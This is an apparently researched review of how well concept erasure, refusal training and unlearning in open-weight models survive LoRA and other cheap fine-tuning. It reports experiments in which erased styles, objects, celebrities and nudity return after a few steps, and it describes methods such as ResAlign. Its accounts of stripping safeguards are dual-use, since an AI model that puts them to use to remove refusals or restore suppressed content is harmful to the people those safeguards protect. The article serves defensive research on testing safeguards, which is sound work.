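# How durable concept erasure and safety tuning are against cheap adapter fine-tuning

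## Open weights, adapters and suppressed abilities

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Before publishing them, developers often try to suppress some of what the model has learned. They train a language model to decline harmful requests or forget hazardous biology, or they edit an image model so that it no longer draws nudity or imitates a living artist. People who download the model can then train it further, which is called fine-tuning, and this can restore what the developer suppressed, sometimes by accident. A safeguard's durability is how much modification it withstands before the suppressed ability returns.

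Fine-tuning used to require hardware close to the developer's own. A much cheaper method now is to train an adapter, a small set of added parameters, while the original weights stay fixed.

### Why the safeguard has to sit in the weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from the system around it, which may include a chat interface, web access and a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. A hosted chatbot's filter runs on the company's servers, where users can't disable it. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs them with their own software and can leave the filter out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external tools valuable to release alongside a model but trivial for users to disable. Monitoring and account bans also fail for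 downloaded models, because both need a server that the developer controls.

The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published later that year, for which Casper and colleagues counted over three million downloads a month. At release, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add mitigations nor revoke access. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous file, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that motivated users can still find copies that others have stored or uploaded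 elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the problem as a shared international interest because the weights and their risks cross borders.

For a protection to last after an open-weight model is released, it has to be in the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. That is slightly too strong, since the framework also acknowledges that leaving hazardous material out of the training data has a lasting effect. The average user's lack of skill offers little protection, because one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. The largest models are somewhat harder to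 misuse, because fine-tuning and running them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

### How language models and image models work

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In these layers, attention gives more weight to the relevant earlier tokens, and further blocks of weights, called MLP layers, process the result. Training has two main stages. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model uses that knowledge, either by supervised fine-tuning on example answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Supervised fine-tuning raises the sum of log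 P(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), the log-probability of each token yₜ in the example answer, given the prompt x and the tokens before it. Refusals can be trained in the same way, by using them as the example answers. This makes the opening words of a refusal more likely than the opening words of the answer the user asked for, but it does not require the model to lose the ability to give that answer.

A text-to-image diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes random noise ε into a captioned picture, in an amount that depends on a step number t. The network receives the noisy picture xₜ, the step number and the caption c, and predicts the noise. The training loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖², where θ is the network's weights. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over a series of steps, with the user's prompt in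 place of the caption. Many models add and remove noise on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end. A separate text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and cross-attention layers inside the denoising network connect these to regions of the picture, such as the word "dog" to the part that will become a dog. These layers are therefore a natural place both to remove a concept and to restore it.

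### Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and a standard optimiser such as Adam stores running averages of each weight's gradient (which indicates how to adjust the weight) and of the gradient's square. Training therefore takes several times as much memory as the model itself. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report that fully fine-tuning GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, took 1.2 terabytes of memory.

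Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, rests on a guess about what fine-tuning does: that the change it makes to each weight matrix is simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

in its place. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, usually tiny beside d and k, and α is a constant that sets the scale of the update. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, and the model behaves at first exactly as it did before.

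A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an ordinary size in a language model, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B each have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 entries, which makes 65,536 trained parameters, or 0.39% of the original number. In general, a rank-r adapter for a d × k matrix has r(d + k) trained parameters instead of d × k. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same sizes in its example and notes that LoRA suits vision models as well as language models.

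LoRA reduces storage the most. When Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Computation falls much less. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts 3N² multiplications and additions for one training pass through a square matrix of width N under full fine-tuning, and 2N² + 6Nr under LoRA, because the signal still has to pass forward and backward through the frozen weights. For the matrix above, LoRA needs 67% as many operations as full fine-tuning. After training, anyone can add BA to W and save the sum as an ordinary model file, which runs as fast as the original.

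Although the adapter has only 0.39% as many parameters as W, it can change all 16.8 million weights at once, because the product BA has as many entries as W. Nothing in the formula limits the size of the change. The rank limits its variety: at rank 8, the update responds to only eight independent directions in the layer's input. In practice, the limit is how much new information the adapter can hold. Thinking Machines varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, then fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, where each attempt yields about one bit of feedback, rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. A run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplies some 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has three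 million parameters.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used a shrunken variant of LoRA to train just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. With reinforcement learning, this raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. They add that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. That possibility complicates conclusions about learning mathematics, but it makes the result more relevant to safeguards, because a suppressed ability also comes from pre-training. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) found a similar effect in a larger model in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. On a 32-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance that full fine-tuning gave.

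Safety behaviour seems to be similarly compact. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested adapters of different ranks on the MLP layers of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and found that rank 1 was enough to make the model safe while keeping its reasoning strong. It cites earlier findings that a single direction in a model's internal activity can often control whether it refuses. If such a small update can add safety behaviour, one of similar size could plausibly remove it, though the experiment tested only adding it.

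*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found very different structures in the weight matrices that the two methods produce, so the methods are not interchangeable even when their scores are equal. A safeguard that survives adapters therefore still needs a separate test against full fine-tuning.

### Four kinds of safeguard

Concept erasure edits an image model so that it no longer generates a chosen object, style or kind of content. A common method fine-tunes the denoising network until its noise prediction for the unwanted prompt matches its prediction for a neutral one, so that a request for a particular painter's style produces a generic painting. Other methods calculate new cross-attention weights directly. In both cases, the network has already learned from pictures of the concept, and the edit changes what it generates from the prompt.

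Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. It targets the model's responses, so a model that refuses to explain something may still be able to explain it.

Unlearning trains a finished language model to no longer show chosen knowledge in its answers to open-ended or multiple-choice questions. The developer needs a forget set, whose influence on the model should be removed, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. Training worsens the model's predictions on the forget set, or scrambles its internal activations on that data, while preserving performance on the retain set.

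Data filtering removes documents on a topic before the model trains on them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied it to biology that could be used for weapons. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls safeguards of this sort ignorance-based, as opposed to refusal-based. Their appeal, as Tse and colleagues put it, is that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. The user can still try to teach the model that capability from scratch, or paste the missing information into the prompt.

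Tamper-resistance training, which can be added to these methods, is meant to make a safeguard survive later changes to the weights. It often does this by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning while the safeguard is being trained.

### Hidden or absent

A model that never produces something may lack the ability or may have it but not use it. The two cases look alike from outside, but the difference matters a great deal to whoever fine-tunes the model next. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tried to tell them apart in very small models, where they could control which abilities the models learned in pre-training.

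Under one definition, a model can have an ability that never shows in its output. Each input has one part that names the task and another, x_d, that carries the data. The model has the ability C if, on all inputs that call for C, a simple linear readout at some layer gives the correct answer f_C(x_d).

In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a small transformer to count letters in artificial strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. They deliberately made the fine-tuning strings contain exactly one more b than a, so the model could keep counting a's and add one. They call this kind of added step a wrapper, a small function g applied to the output of the old ability, f_C, so that the model now computes g(f_C(x_d)) for an input x_d. The fine-tuned model no longer appeared to count a's, but a linear readout of its internal activations could still recover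 the number. When the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons from gently fine-tuned models, performance on the old task improved again.

They also trained the model back towards its original task of counting a's, a procedure they call reverse fine-tuning. If b had been common in the pre-training data, the model regained the skill within 100 to 1,000 steps. If b had been rare, it took about 3,000 steps, moderately fewer than the 4,500 needed by a model that had never learned to count a's.

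The wrapper hypothesis extends these findings to models in general. It holds that fine-tuning rarely removes an ability and mostly adds a thin wrapper that conceals or redirects it. This would explain why safety training is so easy to remove, and it fits the evidence that refusal can depend on a single internal direction. But it remains a hypothesis. The letter-counting models were tiny, and the researchers had deliberately built in the shortcut. They also fine-tuned at learning rates ten to a hundred times lower than in pre-training, which is normal practice but favours shallow changes. In some set-ups, the higher of these rates did alter the model's underlying computation. The hypothesis therefore doesn't rule out a method that changes the model more deeply, and each method of erasure or unlearning needs its own test.

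### Two ways back

Incidental recovery is the return of a suppressed ability after fine-tuning on data unrelated to it. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on its medical notes and find that the model now answers requests it used to decline. Targeted relearning is fine-tuning on examples of the suppressed material to bring the ability back. Hossain and colleagues make a related distinction between accidental and malicious tampering, based on the person's intent. Incidental recovery and targeted relearning differ in the data used, so someone who wants to remove a safeguard can do so through incidental recovery, by fine-tuning on harmless examples.

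What a recovery proves also depends on the fine-tuning data. If a model regains its knowledge of virology after training on unrelated text, that knowledge must still have been in the weights, because the text could not have taught it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods, and they take this as a sign that such methods obscure knowledge without deleting it. Targeted relearning is harder to interpret, because the model may have recovered old knowledge or learned something new from the examples, and the final score is the same in both cases.

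### What a durability test has to report

Casper and colleagues hold that with enough fine-tuning on enough data, anyone can undo the safeguards of any model. On that view, asking whether a safeguard holds is useful only with a stated attack budget, meaning the examples, training steps, computation and number of attempts that the testers allow themselves. A safeguard that survives 5,000 steps will still fail eventually, but an attacker needs far more fine-tuning to undo it than one that survives only 50.

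A test should also report utility, the general ability that a model keeps after a defence or an attack. Careless fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it complies with every harmful request but gives worthless answers, and a test that counts only refusals would record this as a successful attack. Hossain and colleagues found that some of their models looked harmful on the safety measure but had lost much of their competence. They therefore count an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, drops by no more than 10% of its original value. Defences need the same check, because a model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph would also score as safe.

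The third requirement is a comparison model that never had the ability. Jain and colleagues included one in their most realistic experiment. They pre-trained small language models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, fine-tuned them to stop producing twists, and then trained them to produce twists again. The control's pre-training data contained no stories with twists. They used a language model to estimate how many of the resulting stories contained a twist. Several of the fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of stories before the retraining began, so the fairest comparison is with the two that started at the same rate as the control.

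| Share of stories with a twist | At the start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained away, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pre-training | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 300 steps, the models that had once written twists were well ahead, which supports the wrapper hypothesis. After 3,000 steps, they no longer led. A tester who had no control and looked only at the final scores would have taken 75% or 81% as proof of a hidden ability, but the control, which had no ability to recover, also reached 81%. The control also scored 12% at the start, so the baseline was not zero. The percentages are rough. Nearly all of those in the experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on very few stories.

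Comparison models of this kind are expensive because someone has to repeat the pre-training without the material in question. O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing the leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars, so it seems unlikely that anyone but the developer would build a comparison model for one of them.

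## Recovering erased concepts in image models

Much of the research on reversing concept erasure uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight image model from 2022 that is small enough to fine-tune on a single graphics card. Researchers erase a painter's style or an ordinary object, confirm that the usual prompt no longer produces it, and then fine-tune the edited model to see whether the concept returns. It often does, sometimes within minutes. Its return alone does not prove that the concept was still in the weights, because fine-tuning can also teach a model a style it has never seen.

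### How the erasure methods work

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) reverses the mechanism that makes a picture follow its prompt. At each step, an image generator normally predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference between the two. ESD fine-tunes the network to move the other way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, write the training target as

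ε* = ε(c) − η[ε(c) − ε(∅)]

Both predictions on the right come from a frozen copy of the original model, and η sets the strength of the erasure. At η = 1, the target equals ε(∅), so the words "Van Gogh" have no more effect than an empty prompt. At η = 2, the target is the reflection of ε(c) through ε(∅), so the edited model steers away from Van Gogh.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no gradual training. Cross-attention layers convert each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, into a key, which determines where in the picture the word has an effect, and a value, which determines what it contributes. UCE edits only the matrices that make this conversion. For each original matrix W₀ it finds the new matrix W that minimises

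Σ‖We − W₀e*‖² + Σ‖Wp − W₀p‖²

The first sum covers the unwanted embeddings e, each paired with a broader replacement e*, and the second covers embeddings p that should keep working as before. After the edit, for example, a celebrity's name produces roughly the keys and values of "a celebrity". Finding W is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so W can be calculated directly. Li and colleagues erased "parachute" this way in 1.4 seconds, while ESD took nearly three and a half hours.

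SPM leaves the original weights unchanged and attaches small erasing modules, each a one-dimensional adapter trained to suppress the concept. The modules can be moved to other models, but users can also easily leave them out if a developer publishes them as separate files.

AdvUnlearn uses adversarial training to erase a concept. It repeatedly searches for an altered prompt that brings the concept back, then updates the text encoder to withstand that prompt, leaving the denoising network unchanged. It is meant to resist such prompts and, unlike ResAlign, meta-unlearning and SHACE, was not designed to survive fine-tuning.

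Two other methods first look for the parts of the network that matter to the concept. ConceptPrune compares each weight's contribution with and without the concept in the prompt, and uses the comparison to choose which weights to delete. CeFlune, Li and colleagues' own method, adapts a procedure from brain imaging. It records each weight matrix's activity during generation, under the concept's name and under an empty prompt, and averages the records over 60 random starts. It then fine-tunes only the matrices whose two records do not correlate, which it treats as responsive to the concept. For "parachute", it selected six matrices.

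### An adapter restores Van Gogh's style

Li and colleagues tested how well these six methods resist LoRA fine-tuning. They erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each method, then added a new rank-4 adapter to the attention layers of each edited model's denoising network. They trained only the adapter and kept everything else frozen. The training data were 2,000 captioned pictures in Van Gogh's style, which they had generated with the unedited model. Training lasted 100 steps with one picture per step, so each adapter was trained on at most 100 of the pictures.

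Their measure, the erasure rate, is the share of generated images in which a detector does not find the concept. An image counts as a Van Gogh if a classifier ranks him among the ten most likely artists. This lenient rule makes erasure look harder and recovery easier than counting only the classifier's first choice would. The researchers kept only prompts for which the unedited model had produced a recognisable Van Gogh five times out of five, so its erasure rate on them is 0%.

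| Method | Parameters changed to erase "parachute" | Time to erase "parachute" | Van Gogh erasure rate before the adapter | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 816 million | 3.5 hours | 90% | 1.5–18.5% |
| SPM | 1.7 million | 3.2 hours | 53.5% | 1.5–18.5% |
| UCE | 19 million | 1.4 seconds | 43.5% | 1.5–18.5% |
| ConceptPrune | 1 million | 23 minutes | 74.5% | 1.5–18.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 7 million | 53 hours | 92% | 72.5% |
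| CeFlune | 11 million | 36 minutes | 99% | 0% |

(The range in the last column covers four methods together.)

UCE and SPM had not erased the style very well even before fine-tuning, since the detector still found Van Gogh in about half of their images. ESD and CeFlune had erased it well, but fine-tuning reversed nearly all of that erasure. CeFlune's erasure rate fell from 99% to 6.5% in the first 50 steps.

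CeFlune collapsed under adapter fine-tuning even though it had done best against a different kind of attack. Li and colleagues also tried to bring back erased concepts without changing any weights, by searching for unusual prompts, guiding images or starting noise. Five such attacks had an average success rate of 24% against CeFlune, the lowest of any method, compared with 30% against AdvUnlearn and 61% against UCE. A method's resistance to manipulated inputs is therefore weak evidence that it will survive an adapter.

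AdvUnlearn may have done better partly because of where the adapter was placed. AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, which stayed frozen during the test, so the adapter had to learn what "Van Gogh" means from a distorted encoding of the prompt. An adapter in the text encoder, or a longer training run, might have recovered more. Stable Diffusion 1.4's original text encoder is also publicly available on its own, so an edit there only affects people who keep the edited version.

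The training data, 2,000 pictures generated by the unedited model, also made recovery easy. Anyone who can use that model has no reason to repair an edited one. A more realistic user would start from scans of real paintings, and the test doesn't show how many training steps that would take. The test also measured only the erasure rate, not picture quality.

Li and colleagues suggest that the recovery could be useful when the reason for erasing a concept no longer applies, and that future methods should allow for such changes. This makes sense for a company that hosts its own model, because it can easily erase a style and restore it later. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can restore the style too.

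### DreamBooth and reversed erasure

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, used fine-tuning to test what remains of a concept after ESD and UCE erase it. They erased five painters' styles and ten objects, such as a church, a chain saw and a French horn, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried two ways of restoring each one.

The first was DreamBooth, a personalisation technique that people use to put their own dog or product into generated pictures. It fine-tunes the model on a small set of pictures captioned with a rare, made-up word, alongside ordinary pictures of the broader category so that the model doesn't forget what other dogs look like. Liu and Zhang ran it for 500 steps. The second turned ESD around. It trained the edited network for about 200 steps towards the target

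ε(c*) + γ[ε(c) − ε(∅)]

where c is the erased concept, c* a broader one ("a photo of a building" for a church) and γ the strength. ESD subtracts the direction that leads to the concept, and this formula adds it back.

An image classifier recognised the right object in 74.9% of the unedited model's pictures. Erasure with ESD cut that to 0.5%, but reversed ESD brought it back to 76.7%, slightly above the original, and DreamBooth brought it back to 47.0%. Erasure with UCE cut recognition to 11.2%, which reversed ESD raised to 48.8% and DreamBooth to 58.3%. On one consumer graphics card, DreamBooth took about four minutes and reversed ESD about six.

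The averages hide some odd cases. Liu and Zhang timed recovery on the cassette player, which the classifier recognised in only 6.75% of the unedited model's pictures, so there was little to recover. For golf balls, recognition was still 68.5% after erasure with UCE, and fine-tuning with DreamBooth lowered it to 15%, so fine-tuning on a few pictures can evidently damage a concept as well as restore it.

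For painters' styles, Liu and Zhang used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to score how closely each picture matched a text description of the style. ESD lowered the average score from 0.219 to 0.093, and reversed ESD returned it to 0.217. DreamBooth raised it to 0.666, about three times the original. For Caravaggio, the score was 0.226 in the unedited model and 0.971 after DreamBooth. Scores this far above the original can't come only from restoring the erased style, so DreamBooth must also have taught the model something from the example pictures. Liu and Zhang also attribute the excess to guidance from these pictures.

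*LURE* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering erased concepts with three pictures per concept, but a verifier screened the outputs, so the scores are not comparable with these.

### Recovery after training on other pictures

Incidental recovery affects image models too. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the edited models on other subjects. After erasing golf balls, for example, they trained on ten subjects in turn, with 50 pictures of each. The subjects ranged from golf clubs and soccer balls to yoga mats and piano keyboards.

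Pictures of golf clubs often include golf balls, which would spoil the test. George and colleagues therefore instructed the generator of the training pictures to leave golf balls out, and used a classifier to remove any pictures that still contained them. To measure recovery, they generated 100 images from golf-ball prompts and counted how many a second classifier recognised as golf balls. The unedited model scored 98%. ESD had reduced this to 0%, but fine-tuning on the ten subjects raised it to 54%. SalUn, which fine-tunes only the weights most relevant to the concept, went from 0% to 46%. UCE rose only from 1% to 11%, and Receler, which inserts adapters trained partly against adversarial prompts, from 0% to 4%.

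Van Gogh's style came back more readily. After training on ten other styles, including Impressionism and Cubism, its rate rose from 8% to 44% with ESD, from 15% to 70% with SalUn and from 31% to 53% with UCE. No method was reliable across every concept. Receler again held up best for Van Gogh's style, which rose from 0% to 13%, but with the same method nudity rose from 0% to 61%.

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, call the same phenomenon concept resurgence. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. In one task they erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. In another they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on other objects. These are the shares of images from version 1.4 in which a classifier still found the erased concept:

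| Method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Objects, before fine-tuning | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

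The five methods at the top rely on fine-tuning. MACE combines fine-tuning with a direct calculation like the one UCE uses on its own. In a smaller test with ten erased celebrities, just 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough to partly undo MACE's erasure. Some models also produced an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car when the prompt asked for an airplane.

Li and colleagues and Liu and Zhang undid UCE easily, but Suriyakumar and colleagues found no resurgence when they fine-tuned the UCE model with LoRA, and only a little with full fine-tuning. They suggest that it helps to map the name directly onto a broader concept and to keep the edit within the cross-attention layers. The training data probably matters too. UCE cuts the link between a name and a picture, and training on captioned pictures of the erased concept is more likely to restore that link than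 training on other names. UCE's reliance on names would also explain why it does worse on concepts that no single word describes. In the test on violence, hate, harassment and self-harm, 65% of the UCE model's outputs were still unsafe before any fine-tuning.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also looked for a cause in a much simpler diffusion model, where a single matrix W predicts the noise in a picture xₜ as Wxₜ. They represent the erased concept as a set of directions C and assume that erasure has made W's output zero along them. Fine-tuning then produces a gradient, and they prove that the part of it along C is at least

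2√(1 − αₜ) · √γ

Here 1 − αₜ is the share of noise in xₜ, and γ measures the overlap between C and the directions in which fine-tuning on the new pictures moves the weights. They conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable.

The simple model explains why fine-tuning disturbs the erased part of the network, but not why the old concept in particular should reappear. Under the model's assumptions, the gradient along every erased direction is exactly −2√(1 − αₜ), whatever the new pictures show. A network that outputs zero there is failing to predict the noise, and training corrects it. The researchers note that the analysis may not extend to real, nonlinear models.

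### Was the concept still there?

The celebrity results are the best evidence that erasure leaves concepts in the weights, because photographs of other people can't teach a network one actor's face. After training on such photographs, ESD's model generated recognisable likenesses of the erased celebrities in 95% of images. The golf ball results support the same conclusion, provided the screening caught nearly all the golf balls. The style results are weaker evidence, because Van Gogh's style has much in common with the Impressionists', and a classifier might label a picture as his when it only resembles their work.

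Targeted relearning is weaker evidence that a concept survived erasure, because a model can also learn a style it never knew from a few examples. *Opt-In Art* (2024) trained an image model only on photographs, without paintings, drawings or illustrations, then added a LoRA adapter trained on a small sample of one artist's work. In user studies and automatic evaluations, the result imitated the artist about as well as leading models trained on huge collections of art.

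Neither Li and colleagues nor Liu and Zhang fine-tuned a model that had never seen the concept, so their final scores don't show whether the erased models recovered it or learned it afresh. The speed of relearning might show this. Van Gogh's style returned after at most 100 pictures, and a model trained only on photographs may well need more. Training such a model with the same adapter for the same 100 steps would show whether it does. DreamBooth is an especially poor test on its own because people use it to teach models new subjects.

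Reversed ESD could be more informative because its target comes from a network's own predictions. If that network is the erased model, it must still contain the direction towards a church, and the recovery to 76.7% is strong evidence of hidden knowledge. If it is the original model, the erased model may just be copying it. Liu and Zhang describe the signal as internal to the erased model, but their formula is ambiguous because it uses θ, whereas they write the erased weights as θ′ elsewhere.

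*From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, compared unlearned models with models retrained without the unlearned data. It used image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories and take far less compute to retrain than image generators. Unlearning particular training examples reduced the classifiers' accuracy on those examples to around 50%, and fine-tuning on the remaining data alone brought it back to nearly 100%. A model retrained without the examples did not show this recovery, so the unlearned models must have kept some trace of them.

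Other recovery tests fail the same check. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports that a linear readout of an unlearned classifier's internal features restores nearly all of its original accuracy. This does not prove that the knowledge remained, because a network that never had the knowledge can score almost as well. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) tested networks that had never trained on one of the ten handwritten digits. After a refit of the last layer alone, they recognised that digit 95.3% of the time, only slightly below the 96.8% to 98.5% scored by networks that had been through five unlearning methods. Features learned from the other nine digits were evidently good enough to recognise the tenth.

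A stricter measure in *Forgetting by Rewriting* separated the unlearned networks from the retrained ones. It maps a network's internal features onto those of the original network and then measures accuracy on the missing digit. The retrained networks averaged 59%, while the unlearned ones scored between 84% and 97%. The unlearned networks had kept some information specific to the digit that the simpler test could not detect.

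The distinction matters less to someone who wants to keep a style out of an open-weight model than it does to a scientist. Even perfect erasure would leave at best a model like the one in *Opt-In Art*, which learned an artist's style from a few examples. Better erasure can stop a style from coming back by accident and may raise the number of pictures or training steps needed to bring it back on purpose, but it can't stop someone who has the artist's pictures from teaching the model the style again.

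### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Flux

The recovery experiments on image generators described above used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 2.1. Both denoise with a U-Net, a network built largely from convolutions, with cross-attention layers that bring in the text. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use a transformer that processes text and picture together. They are also trained by flow matching to predict a velocity, the direction to move from noise towards a picture, whereas the older models predict the noise. Flux.1-dev has 12 billion parameters, compared with about one billion in the older models.

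Erasure methods vary in how well they work on newer models. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE raised the average erasure rate across six concepts from 14% to 69%. When Li and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion 3, the rate barely rose, from 31% to 35%. The starting rate was higher on Stable Diffusion 3 because they had chosen prompts that worked on the older model. ESD erased Van Gogh completely from Stable Diffusion 3 but badly damaged the model, whose score for matching pictures to ordinary captions fell from 25.4 to 14.5. SalUn averaged 93% erasure with no loss on captions. CeFlune reached 97% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 93% on Flux. Li and colleagues adapted the older methods themselves, so poor results may partly reflect the conversion.

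The adapter test covered only Stable Diffusion 1.4, so CeFlune's 93% on Flux does not show how long the erasure would last. LoRA works on any weight matrix, so there is no obvious reason why an adapter could not restore a style in the newer models too. But a hundred steps on a one-billion-parameter model does not indicate how many Flux would need, and each step on Flux takes more compute. UCE's resistance to unrelated training data is the least likely result to transfer, because it seems to depend on separate cross-attention layers that the newer models don't have.

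## Erasure methods designed to survive fine-tuning

ESD and most other erasure methods adjust the weights until the released model no longer produces the concept, without accounting for later fine-tuning. Three newer methods are designed to account for it. ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning during erasure. Meta-unlearning is meant to set the weights so that relearning the erased concept damages related, harmless ones. SHACE keeps the erasure out of the parts of the network that fine-tuning changes least.

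### ResAlign

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, designed ResAlign mainly to stop Stable Diffusion from producing sexual images. It minimises

L_harm(θ) + αR(θ) + β[L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ)]

where θ is the weights at release and θ_FT the weights after a user has fine-tuned them. L_harm is the usual denoising loss on sexual images with its sign reversed, so lowering it makes the model worse at drawing them. R measures how far the model's noise predictions for ordinary prompts have drifted from the original model's. The bracket is the harmful ability that fine-tuning gives back, and α and β set the balance between the terms.

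The bracket is hard to minimise because θ_FT is the result of many training steps. To find out how a change in θ would affect it, a program would normally have to store the whole run and work backwards through every step. ResAlign avoids this by assuming that fine-tuning ends close to where it began. It treats θ_FT as the weights θ′ that minimise

L_FT(θ′) + (1/2γ)‖θ′ − θ‖²

Here L_FT is the user's training loss, and the second term penalises distance from the starting point. The lowest value of this expression is called the Moreau envelope. At the minimum the gradient is zero, and differentiating that condition with respect to θ gives an equation for x, the gradient that ResAlign needs:

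(H + I/γ)x = g/γ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_FT at θ_FT, I is the identity matrix, and g is the gradient of L_harm at θ_FT. Li, Gu and colleagues set γ to 1, which turns the equation into x = g − Hx. The program starts from x = 0 and repeatedly substitutes the current x into the right-hand side. The first pass gives x = g, which would be exact if any change in θ carried over unchanged to θ_FT, and later passes correct the error. Five passes are enough, and the program does not need to store H or the intermediate steps of the fine-tuning run.

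A developer can't know what data or settings a future user will choose, so ResAlign simulates several short fine-tuning runs before each update and averages the resulting gradients. Each run uses a random sample of data and random settings, including the number of steps (5 to 30) and whether to use full fine-tuning or LoRA. The idea comes from meta-learning, which normally prepares a model to learn new tasks quickly, but ResAlign uses it to make one task harder to relearn.

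This variety seems to matter more than the new gradient. Li, Gu and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured how often the fine-tuned model produced sexual images. The rate was 22.7% with none of the components and 18.3% with the gradient alone. Varying the data then lowered it to 3.2%, and varying the settings lowered it to 1.9%.

They also offer a theoretical explanation, which assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights a small distance σ in a random direction. Under that assumption, the expected value of the bracket is about (σ²/2d) times the trace of L_harm's matrix of second derivatives, where d is the number of weights. Minimising the bracket then favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect. Real fine-tuning does not move weights at random, and the trace can also be small because large positive and negative curvatures cancel out. The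 researchers acknowledge the second problem and call the analysis qualitative.

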